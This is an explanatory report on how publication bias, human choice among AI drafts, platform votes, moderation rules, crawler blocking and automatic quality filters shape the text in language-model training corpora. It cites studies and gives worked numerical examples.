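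Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports in psychology published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, which was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Suppose selection explains the whole difference, and 44 per cent of psychologists' results would be positive if every study were published. To raise that share to 96 per cent, authors and journals together would have to make a positive result about 30 times as likely to be published as any other. This is close to Andrews and Kasy's estimate from replications. But the ratio depends on only about six negative papers out of 152. It would be about 63 if there were three, and about 15 if there were twelve.

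Selection among finished studies may not explain the whole difference. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel lists several practices that could produce it. Researchers may not submit negative studies, and journals may reject them. Researchers may also try several analyses and report the one that worked, which is selection within a study. Or they may look at the results and then write the introduction as if they had predicted them. This is rewriting, since the data stay the same but a failed prediction is presented as a successful one. Psychologists might also choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses, in which case the two groups of studies would differ from the start.

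High success rates can also come from easy tests. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles on machine learning for equations of fluid flow. The new method reportedly beat the traditional one in 93 per cent of them, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on a weak version of the traditional method. Publishing every such comparison would not remove that error.

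### Whether models inherit publication bias

The reweighting formula implies that a model trained on journals should overestimate how often studies succeed. Lee argues that models do inherit this bias and proposes a test. Researchers would give a model only what was known at the start of each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and ask it to estimate the probability of success. Systematically high estimates for the trials that failed would support Lee's argument.

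Lee proposes this test without running it. The trials would have to end after the model's training cutoff, since otherwise their results could be in its training data. Overconfidence could also come from preference training, if people like encouraging answers. Lee's other proposal handles that objection better, because it compares medical fields to see whether models overestimate success most where the published record is most skewed. There is no obvious reason why preference training would produce that pattern.

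*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to quantify the problem. It defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, it puts these shares at 92 per cent and 36 per cent, a gap of 0.56. Chauhan then supposes that an automated research system favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it writes about them and 1.2 when it evaluates the result, for a combined factor of 2.18. Chauhan calls these first-order estimates, not measurements of any working system. The gap is also rough, because a true finding can fail to replicate when the second study is too small.

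The evidence on summaries is more direct. Chauhan cites Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who found that language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, and that their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to broaden a claim. This is a serious fault, but missing null results need not be the cause. A model could also learn to overgeneralise from press releases, or from people who prefer answers without qualifications.

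None of these works isolates the effect of publication bias on a model. That would require training two models in the same way on equal amounts of text, one on a field's published studies and the other on all the studies the field carried out. Lee cites Toniato and colleagues (2025), who improved a language model's predictions in chemistry by adding failed reactions to its training data. Their result shows that failures are informative, which is some reason to think that leaving them out does harm.

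### Choosing one AI draft from several

A writer with a chatbot can generate several drafts, post one and delete the others. We can measure the information in this choice in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among n equally likely drafts contains log₂ n bits, so a choice among four contains two bits and a choice among 18 contains about 4.2.

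These bits limit how far the choice can move the distribution of posted text, but the actual movement is usually smaller. A writer who picks one of four drafts at random makes a two-bit choice but doesn't move the distribution. If the writer always picks the best draft by some fixed ranking, the limit is the best-of-n bound, which is 0.92 bits for four drafts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives this bound. The other 1.08 bits are the information that the three discarded drafts all ranked below the winner, which is lost when the writer deletes them.

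Choosing more often has a much larger effect than choosing among a few more drafts. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a writing tool that shows GPT-3's continuations as branches, so that a writer can pick one, continue from there and pick again. A writer who picks one of four versions of each paragraph, for ten paragraphs, makes choices that total 20 bits. This can make the finished text up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable as it would be from the model alone, compared with at most four times for one choice among four complete drafts.

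In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the essayist Gwern estimated how many bits of information such choices added to an illustration made with Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of picking one image in four added at most 20 bits, and the written prompt added about 20 more. A style reference and a profile built from over 9,000 earlier ratings added at most another 22. The total, including some small edits, was under 65 bits. Gwern treats all the figures as upper limits because many of the choices were predictable.

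Only some of those bits come from selection. A prompt changes the source distribution from which the model generates, while picking an image changes only how the outputs are weighted. Editing can produce text the model would hardly ever have generated. If a writer replaces one word in a draft with a word to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand, that edit contributes about ten bits, more than a choice among 18 complete drafts. To get the same word by selection alone, the writer would need about a thousand attempts at that point in the text.

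### What writers keep and editors accept

Published texts rarely show how much selection and how much editing went into them. In 2020 the *Guardian* printed an essay by GPT-3, and Mind Matters (2020), an outlet with strong opinions about AI, objected that the editors had picked and rearranged the machine's text until it made sense. When editors splice several outputs together, the published essay is not one of the model's outputs, so no selection weight can account for it.

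After a suggestion from the statistician Andrew Gelman, one blogger published every prompt and completion from a writing experiment so that readers could separate his part from the model's. The settings in Inframethodology's *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* include "Best of: 18", which makes the software generate 18 completions and return the one with the highest average probability per token. The software had therefore discarded most of the completions before the writer saw anything, and even a careful record of what a person kept would not show that selection.

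Gwern reports that almost all the images for another illustration were unsuitable, and that many discarded ones were malformed or missed the point. This suggests that people often reject outputs for obvious defects. As models improve and produce fewer defects, people can choose more by taste. But these are individual accounts by unusually committed users, one of them about pictures, and they do not show what ordinary chatbot users keep, delete or change.

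Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and that a detection company flagged 21 per cent of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Neither figure shows whether reviewers accept AI-assisted papers at a different rate from other papers.

A difference in raw acceptance rates wouldn't show whether reviewers favor or reject AI-assisted writing either, because authors who use AI may have less experience, worse English or weaker results than those who don't. To isolate selection, researchers could prepare versions of the same manuscripts with and without AI assistance and assign them to reviewers at random. To study how ordinary writers select text, they would need the rejected drafts and a record of every edit to the draft the writer kept.

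### When editing brings text closer to the truth

Writers and editors can improve published text rather than distort it. Editors correct mistakes, reviewers catch bad arguments, and a writer who notices a false statement in an AI draft can throw the draft away. Gordon and Van Durme report that Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and only 126 of the reverse. Frequency is a limited guide to the quality of a claim, though. In an evaluation of 480 claims, people rated those Knext had found at least twice above those it had found once, but further repetitions made little difference.

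Correcting reports and selecting among them can have opposite effects on the share of published reports that describe a success. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 200 work, and a tenth of the draft reports give the wrong outcome. The drafts then describe 180 of the working treatments and 80 of the useless ones as successes, or 26 per cent in all. An editor who corrects every mistake lowers the share to the true 20 per cent. If the same editor is also 1.4 times as likely to publish a success as a failure, the share returns to 26 per cent. If the editor is 30 times as likely, it rises to 88 per cent, even though every published report is accurate.

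Correction therefore tends to improve accuracy more than selection reduces it on questions such as the boiling point of a liquid or the date of a treaty, which have a single answer that nobody would choose for being interesting. Selection tends to have the larger effect on questions about how often something happens, because the error comes from missing reports, and checking the published ones cannot reveal it.

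When a writer chooses among AI drafts, the accuracy of what they post depends largely on whether they can recognise a correct draft. If each of four independent drafts has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, a writer who can recognise a correct one will have one to post 97 per cent of the time. If wrong drafts tend to sound more confident, a writer who can't tell and picks the most confident draft will be right less often than if they had posted the first one.

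## Platform votes, content rules and crawling permissions

Once a text is online, readers vote on it, moderators may delete it, and the site's owner decides which crawlers may copy it. Few of these people are thinking about language models, but their decisions affect which texts enter a training corpus.

### Reddit votes as a filter

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, the best-known corpus built on votes, which contains millions of web pages (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A page qualified if a Reddit post with at least 3 karma linked to it. Reddit users post links and vote on them, and a post's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI wanted about 40 gigabytes of text of more reliable quality than Common Crawl's. OpenAI took the links from all posts up to December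 2017, removed duplicate addresses, left out Wikipedia and cleaned the rest with rules it did not disclose.

This threshold applies to the score of the post rather than the page it links to, and people may vote for a funny title without opening the link. A page whose post had 30,000 karma also counted no more than one whose post had 3, because each address entered the dataset only once. Repeated posting did improve a page's chance of qualifying. If each post has a one-in-five chance of reaching 3 karma, independently of the others, a page posted once has a 20 per cent chance of qualifying, and a page posted ten times has an 89 per cent chance. Pages that nobody posted were left out, however good they were.

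Three karma is also a low threshold, since a Reddit post starts with one point from its own author. Early votes also influence later ones. In a randomised experiment on a news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some new comments a single artificial upvote, and those comments' final scores were 25 per cent higher on average. For a post near the threshold, one early vote could therefore determine whether the linked page entered the corpus.

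### The same votes as preference labels

Developers can also train reward models on votes. *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2025) derives preferences from upvotes and downvotes in Reddit communities that answer questions. The dataset has 385,000 preferences in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Its successor, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million in 129 areas and adds answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

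More people see an early comment than a late one, so a higher score may only reflect a larger audience. To reduce this problem, the dataset treats the higher-scoring of two comments as preferred only if it was posted later. Such a comment scored higher despite having had less time to collect votes.

One community's taste can thus affect a model twice, through a corpus filter and through a reward model. If its voters favour jokes over serious answers by three to one, and both stages apply that preference in full, their combined effect is to favour jokes by nine to one. In practice the two preferences overlap less, because WebText used votes on links and SHP uses votes on comments, and people may want different things from links and comments.

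### Ranking by engagement

Platforms also use votes, clicks and replies to decide which posts to show first. This changes what people see and can change what they write.

Milli and colleagues used Twitter to study the first effect in 2023. They compared the posts that the ranking algorithm chose for each user with the newest posts from the accounts that user followed. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger and hostility towards political opponents. The comparison is good evidence of selection because the ranking had not made anyone write those posts.

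Evidence for the second effect comes from Brady and colleagues (2021), who followed 7,331 Twitter users over time. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. In experiments on a simulated platform, where the researchers controlled the feedback, rewarding outrage also increased it. Such feedback changes the source distribution by changing what people post. However, the experiments varied likes and shares, which ranking affects only indirectly, by giving some posts a larger audience.

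For a corpus, the effect on writers probably matters more than the effect on visibility. A crawler copies a page once, whether ten people have read it or ten million. Visibility matters mainly when it brings links for crawlers to follow, quotations on other pages, or enough votes to pass a filter like WebText's.

### Stack Exchange's bans on AI answers

Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) reports that moderators banned the answers because they read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. The ban was still in place when DevClass published *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. In 2024 Stack Exchange announced that every site in its network would at least require authors to attribute AI-generated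 content, and that individual sites could choose a full ban instead.

At first, moderators enforced the ban using detection software and their own judgement, deleting answers and suspending some accounts. In 2023 the company told them to stop acting on answers merely because they seemed to be AI-generated, as summarised in a post on one of the network's sites, *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*. Moderators were on strike from June to August that year. The selection weight of an AI answer may therefore have changed several times in a year while the written ban stayed the same.

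Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, compared 18 communities that had announced bans by April 2023 with others that had not. They ran a detector on 230,000 answers and counted the 3.6 per cent that scored above 90 per cent as AI-generated. The two groups had similar rates of AI-generated answers before the bans. Afterwards the rate fell sharply, though not to zero, in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

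The bans also changed behaviour. In a matched sample, the number of questions rose by about 13 per cent, and the share that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of about 16 per cent. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology. Questions and answers also became longer and more sociable. A corpus built from these sites after a ban would therefore contain different human writing, and reweighting the old answers would not reproduce it.

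The actual deletions are harder to count because deleted answers disappear from the public archive. Liu compared copies of the archive from September 2023 and April 2024, excluding Stack Overflow. Of 3.55 million answers, 4,663 (0.13 per cent) had disappeared, including 1,867 written after ChatGPT's release. On sites with many programming questions, the deleted answers from after the release had nearly twice the rate of words that language models overuse. Moderators therefore seem to have removed the more machine-like answers, but too few to affect how often those words appear overall. Neither copy includes answers deleted before September 2023, when many of the bans were new.

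Better software could help moderators find more of these answers. In a field study on Stack Overflow, *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) flagged 146 answers, and moderators accepted most of the flags it submitted. It had trouble with short answers and with long passages of code. The high acceptance rate shows that moderators found most of the flags convincing, but it doesn't measure how many AI answers the tool missed.

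According to DevClass, Stack Exchange has tested a way to admit AI answers on three sites, including Arts and Crafts and Raspberry Pi. An AI-written answer stays hidden until established users have checked, edited and approved it. Machine-written text could then officially enter the archive after human review.

### Wikipedia's deletion rules

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules in stages. In August 2025 it let administrators delete some AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion. This rule, called G15, covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that apparently had no reasonable human review, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists signs of such pages, including leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and citations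 to papers that don't exist.

On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia editors went further and prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided the model adds no content and a person reviews the result (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). They may also use models to translate articles from other Wikipedias. German Wikipedia's editors had already voted, 208 to 108, for a ban that also covers discussion pages (The Decoder, 2026, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*).

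If a user has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also allows other editors to undo that user's edits from the same period without reviewing each one. They may propose an article for deletion if the user is its only significant author, and an administrator can delete it after five days if nobody objects. Anyone may restore the text, but only after checking all of it against its sources.

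How much AI text the rules catch depends on whether anyone notices it. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 warning tags that editors placed on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026. Three people placed about 70 per cent of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. A few volunteers therefore largely decided which pages received extra scrutiny, though a tag does not delete a page and the researchers did not test whether the editors were right.

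*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) lets us estimate roughly how many AI-generated articles detectors miss. It ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. One flagged 156, the other 96, and only 45 were on both lists. Each detector was set to flag at most 1 per cent of older, human-written articles, so up to 29 flags on each list may be mistakes. If we remove 29 from each and assume that the detectors miss articles independently, there were about 189 AI articles (127 × 67 / 45), and both detectors missed about 40 of them. The true number is probably higher, because an article that one detector misses is likely to be missed by the other.

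### Rules for mass-produced pages

Search engines and preprint servers face a similar problem, but their rules depend less on spotting a machine's style. Since March 2024 Google's spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The policy applies whether people or machines write the pages. Google's software and human reviewers can lower such pages in the results or remove them. In April 2024 the company reported 45 per cent less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results. That figure includes spam written by people and does not measure how much remained.

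A page that Google removes from its results is still on the web, and Common Crawl can copy it. The rule therefore protects people who search much more than it protects a corpus. It may still indirectly reduce the number of such pages in a corpus, since people have less reason to produce pages that get no visitors.

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, restricted review papers in computer science after noticing more AI-written ones. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found that review papers did have a higher percentage of AI-written text than other papers. But there are so many more of the others that most of the papers detected as AI-written were not reviews. The restriction therefore misses most of its target and also reduces the share of human-written reviews in any corpus built from the site.

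### Whether style rules remove AI text or hide it

A rule that people enforce by looking for signs of AI can reduce the amount of AI text while making the rest harder to recognise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, and half of those have obvious signs. Editors delete 80 per cent of the obvious ones, 10 per cent of the other AI articles and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the human ones. The AI share falls from 10 to 5.9 per cent. Of the remaining AI articles, 82 per cent have no obvious signs, up from 50 per cent.

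A detector that responds only to obvious signs of AI writing would overstate the effect of the deletions. It would flag 5 per cent of articles before the deletions and 1.1 per cent afterwards, a fall of nearly 80 per cent, when AI articles had become only about 40 per cent less common. Ma and colleagues' comparison has this weakness, and so does Stack Exchange's test of a notice reminding authors of the ban. The notice reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-generated without significantly changing how many questions got answers. Some authors may have stopped using AI, but others may have edited its answers more carefully.

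The same doubt applies to *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a report by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that runs Wikipedia-writing courses. Wiki Education began warning its students about AI text in autumn 2025, and the share of their content flagged by a detector called Pangram has since fallen to just above 10 per cent. It acknowledges it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and it expects tools that disguise such text to improve. If people used these tools to avoid being flagged, the text would change because it was rewritten, and selection would only be their reason for rewriting it.

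Liu found that across 170 Stack Exchange sites, the use of 56 words that language models overuse rose about 14 per cent above its earlier trend. On the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, use of these words rose about 29 per cent relative to ordinary words of similar frequency, but on the most edited third it did not rise. This could mean that habitual editors used AI less, or that they removed its typical words before posting. The pattern also held among answers that nobody had edited after posting, so later edits cannot be the whole explanation. Liu had no data on who used AI and did not record which sites banned it, so the study cannot show what effect the bans had.

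What readers recognise as AI writing also depends on the setting. Vermont students surveyed by Morgenstern and colleagues associated AI with neutral, unemotional prose, while Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. AI text in a flat encyclopaedic tone is therefore more likely to stay on Wikipedia than text that describes a village as breathtaking. Tests of AI-text detectors have seldom reflected such settings. *TSM-Bench* (2026) is among the first to use specific Wikipedia tasks, such as writing a new paragraph or changing a sentence's style while keeping its meaning.

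A decisive test would need texts whose true origin is known, which none of these studies had. Researchers could submit articles that are human-written, machine-written, or machine-written but edited, and record which survive. Doing this on a live encyclopaedia would mean knowingly adding bad text, so a private copy with volunteer moderators would be better.

Checking claims against their sources avoids part of the difficulty. Wiki Education's earlier review, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, found that more than two-thirds of the articles Pangram had flagged contained claims missing from the sources they cited. The nonprofit now uses the detector only to decide which text to check, and lets students keep flagged text if they can show where each claim comes from. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, English Wikipedia's guideline also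 says editors should not reject text for its style alone, because some people write like language models. Checking sources can expose an unsupported claim whatever the style of the text, but someone still has to choose that page to check.

### Permission to crawl

Text that passes moderation can still be off limits to corpus builders. A site's owner can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may copy its pages, but this is only a request and crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains used in popular corpora and found that restrictions had increased rapidly within a year. About 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a corpus built from Common Crawl, had become fully restricted, as had 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

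That difference is a selection effect. If someone rebuilt C4 and obeyed every restriction, they would keep 95 per cent of the whole corpus but only 72 per cent of the text from the important sources, so those sources' share of the corpus would fall by about a quarter. The sites' terms of service were stricter and restricted 45 per cent of C4.

Losing a source can change a model's predictions even if no publisher selects texts by what they claim. If newspapers call a herbal remedy unproven more often than health blogs do, and a larger share of newspapers block crawlers, descriptions of the remedy as unproven become rarer in the corpus. As with the journal that favoured vaccine studies, a model that can tell the sources apart should still predict each source's text correctly, but a question typed into a chatbot usually doesn't indicate a source.

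In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites that join its network, unless the owner chooses to admit them. Its servers reject the crawlers' requests, which is a stronger barrier than robots.txt. Earlier blocking came mostly from publishers who cared enough to act, but default blocking also excludes sites whose owners have no opinion. It affects new sites more than old ones.

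Blocking also tends to make a corpus older, because existing archives can keep pages copied before a block but don't receive the publisher's new ones. Developers can still get some text by paying for it or through another agreement. According to DevClass, Stack Overflow has set itself up as a source of data for AI assistants. A company with such access and a university team that relies on Common Crawl could therefore apply the same quality filter but train their models on different selections of human writing.

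## Automatic filters that choose which web pages enter a corpus

Common Crawl's archive from before 2023 holds about 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used programs to reduce it to DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent of the total. Most corpus builders use similar steps, some of which select for traits that the builders did not intend.

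### From web page to corpus

A crawler saves a web page as code, with the article surrounded by menus, cookie notices and advertisements, so the first step is to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies extracted text files, but they keep much of the menu text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built the open corpus FineWeb from 96 of Common Crawl's periodic crawls, as they describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They ran a separate extraction program on the original pages, and models trained on its output scored higher on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) than models trained on the ready-made files. Li and colleagues also got better models from two such programs than from the ready-made files.

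One filter uses a small classifier to estimate how likely each page is to be in English. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that this filter alone left 28 per cent of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl. Requiring at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of" left 50 per cent, and limiting repeated lines and phrases left 45 per cent. These and similar rules together left 13 per cent.

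Some rules edit pages as well as selecting them. C4's builders deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule removed about 30 per cent of tokens and gave the largest gain of any C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short descriptions. They considered this too much text to lose, so they instead dropped whole pages on which no more than 12 per cent of lines end in punctuation, which removed 10 per cent of tokens. Either rule could easily remove text from a poem or a chat log.

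To find rules for filtering web pages, FineWeb's developers compared over 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl. They then trained models to test 16 candidate rules and kept the three that raised benchmark scores most. The choice of benchmarks therefore influenced which pages FineWeb contains, even before anyone applied a quality classifier.

Deduplication removes repeated text. FineWeb's software groups documents that are at least about 75 per cent similar and keeps one at random from each group. If a text has k copies, each has a 1/k chance of being kept, so extra copies do not make the text appear more often in the corpus.

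Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 crawls together, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest crawls, because most of their text also appeared in later ones. For one crawl from 2013, they trained one model on the tenth that remained and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting, probably because useful pages stay online for years and reappear in later crawls, while much junk appears only once.

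FineWeb was deduplicated separately for each crawl, so a page that stayed online unchanged can appear in it many times, which gives long-lived pages more weight. The corpus had 36 trillion tokens after the first filtering rules, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after the remaining rules.

The last step, which not every corpus has, is a quality classifier. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these grades and kept the pages it graded 3 or higher, which held about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. In a comparison of models with 1.7 billion parameters, this filtering raised accuracy from 33 to 37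 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a test of school science.

DCLM-Baseline's classifier learned from examples of good text instead of grades. According to Mansour and Heckel, these were instruction data from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of questions and answers for training chatbots, and high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community that explains things in simple terms. Reddit votes therefore influenced this filter too, but only by helping to select the classifier's examples.

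Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier using single words and pairs of adjacent words worked best, provided they chose its training examples carefully. A model with 7 billion parameters scored between 35 and 44 per cent on MMLU, depending on the details of the filter. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing a model's training text. The classifiers' designers therefore selected text that improved a model's scores, which need not be text a careful reader would call well written.

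### What a quality classifier ranks

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse classifiers that learn to tell a small "good" set from ordinary web text. Let H(x) be the probability of a page x in the good set and L(x) its probability in the ordinary corpus. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, the best possible score for x, meaning the probability that it came from the good set, is

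H(x) / (H(x) + L(x)) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = H(x) / L(x).

The score increases with the ratio r, so ranking pages by either one gives the same order. A page can rank high because it is common in the good set or because it is rare on the ordinary web. The filter keeps every page whose ratio exceeds some cutoff. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also applies a cutoff, but it predicts a grade, so the ratio does not describe it directly.

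We illustrate the consequences with an invented web that has four kinds of page. We assume that the classifier recognises each kind perfectly, and we filter the web first mildly, then strictly.

| Kind of page | Ordinary web | Good set | Ratio | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop listings | 60% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| News | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 75% | 0% |
| How-to guides | 9% | 40% | 4.4 | 22.5% | 90% |
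| Exam questions with answers | 1% | 10% | 10 | 2.5% | 10% |

The strict filter removes news, the largest part of the good set, because news is also common on the ordinary web. Exam questions are the smallest part of the good set but have the highest ratio of good-set share to web share. Under any threshold, the surviving pages keep the same relative proportions as on the ordinary web, so even the mild filter does not reproduce the good set's mixture.

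The KL divergence of the corpus from the good set is 1.08 without filtering and 0.17 after the mild filter. After the strict filter it is infinite, because the corpus no longer contains any news, which makes up half of the good set. A real model would still give news some probability. If that were 1 per cent, the divergence would be 1.64, which is worse than with no filter. Exam questions become more common as the filter gets stricter, so a model tested on them might keep improving.

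Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 350 million parameters, which they trained on increasingly strict selections from the web corpus RedPajama-V2, using several different good sets. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose as the filter became stricter, although the strictest selection did worse when the good set was web mathematics. Loss on the good set usually fell at first and then rose. The exception was a classifier that used ARC-Easy itself as the good set. With two of the good sets, some strict filters left the model worse at predicting the good set than a model trained on unfiltered text.

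Nait Saada and colleagues then divided one good set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top tenth kept falling, while loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply, as it would for exam questions and news in the table. The filter was in effect selecting within the good set too. They argue that this helps, because the part of a good set that resembles ordinary web text is probably worse. Their evidence comes mainly from exam-style tests, so the conclusion may not hold for a model meant to write news.

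Importance sampling is instead meant to reproduce the good set's proportions. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of machine-written answers, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca but a lower benchmark score than the classifier. When the good set was the benchmark itself, matching it closely improved the score.

The researchers tested whether filtering is only a substitute for having enough good text. They used OpenOrca to select the best fifth of the web corpus and treated the result as a large good set. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1 per cent. They also used the set as the good examples for a new classifier, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent of the web corpus, as ranked by that classifier, scored 53.8 per cent. But the large set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment does not show that filtered web pages would beat an unlimited supply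 of textbooks.

A classifier can also learn irrelevant differences. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than ordinary web documents, and the classifier treated shortness as a sign of quality. Removing the long texts from OpenOrca did not fix this. The preference for short texts disappeared only when the researchers made the ordinary examples equally short.

They also tested whether the classifier's ranking behaves like a general scale of quality. For comparison, they created a clear scale by scrambling the word order in varying proportions of documents. A model trained on a cleaner mixture usually had a lower loss on a more scrambled mixture than a model trained on that scrambled mixture. The classifier's ranking showed no such order, and in one comparison, training on text from the middle of the ranking worked better than training on the top 5 per cent. They recommend using classifiers mainly to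 remove bad text, not to select a small top-ranked share.

### Whose writing the filters remove

None of the filters described so far considers who wrote a page, but they can still affect groups of people unequally because groups differ in their style and subjects. C4's builders also removed pages containing any word on a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimates that this removed 42 per cent of documents in African-American English and 6 per cent of those in white-aligned American English. By these estimates, 58 per cent of the former and 94 per cent of the latter were kept, so the ratio of African-American English documents to white-aligned ones fell by more than a third.

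GPT-3's developers used a quality classifier to select web pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt that classifier and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond well to other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary awards.

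Later audits cover more filters. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used the self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites to work out who had made them, and applied ten quality and language filters. Some quality classifiers acted much like topic filters. Some language filters missed English text from certain parts of the world, so a writer's text can be excluded before any program has judged its quality.

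FineWeb-Edu's classifier also changes the mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues found that it strongly favoured education, history, culture and politics, and reduced business, entertainment and travel. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) sorted pages into 26 subject areas and also found that scores differed widely between them. An educational filter is meant to give science pages high grades, which is a problem only if developers treat the grade as a measure of quality for every purpose.

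Penedo and colleagues compared how well models trained on FineWeb and on its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu, predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting tweets in African-American English. It was also worse on Reddit and on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The filter may therefore disfavour informal writing in general rather than this dialect in particular, though the model predicts the dialect less well in either case.

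### Wikipedia style and machine-written pages

Two of the corpora that Mansour and Heckel studied, RedPajama-V2 and the web part of Dolma, were openly filtered for similarity to Wikipedia. Their builders used a language model to measure how similar each page was and, in the versions studied, left out the least similar group. An educational classifier is supposed to score pages on their content instead.

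Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, restructure each like a Wikipedia article while preserving its information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose slightly more. Rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas.

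FineWeb-Edu's classifier would have rejected the original versions of 6 or 7 per cent of the pages but admitted the rewritten ones (the paper gives both figures). That is a large share for a filter that keeps about 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens. Someone could exploit this weakness to get propaganda into a training corpus, and a website owner could get a page past the filter by accident by asking a chatbot to tidy it up.

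The grades the classifier learned from may be part of the problem. Human annotators graded 100 documents using the same instructions as the language model, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages. Some of the increase in scores after rewriting could also be deserved, since a clear explanation can teach more than a muddled one with the same facts.

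A language model wrote every Wikipedia-style page in the experiment, so their scores may have risen because the classifier favours machine-written text or because it favours encyclopaedic style. A control in which the same model rewrote the pages as forum posts would help separate these explanations. If those scores also rose, the classifier would be responding to machine wording or to tidiness in general, and if they fell, it would be responding to encyclopaedic style.

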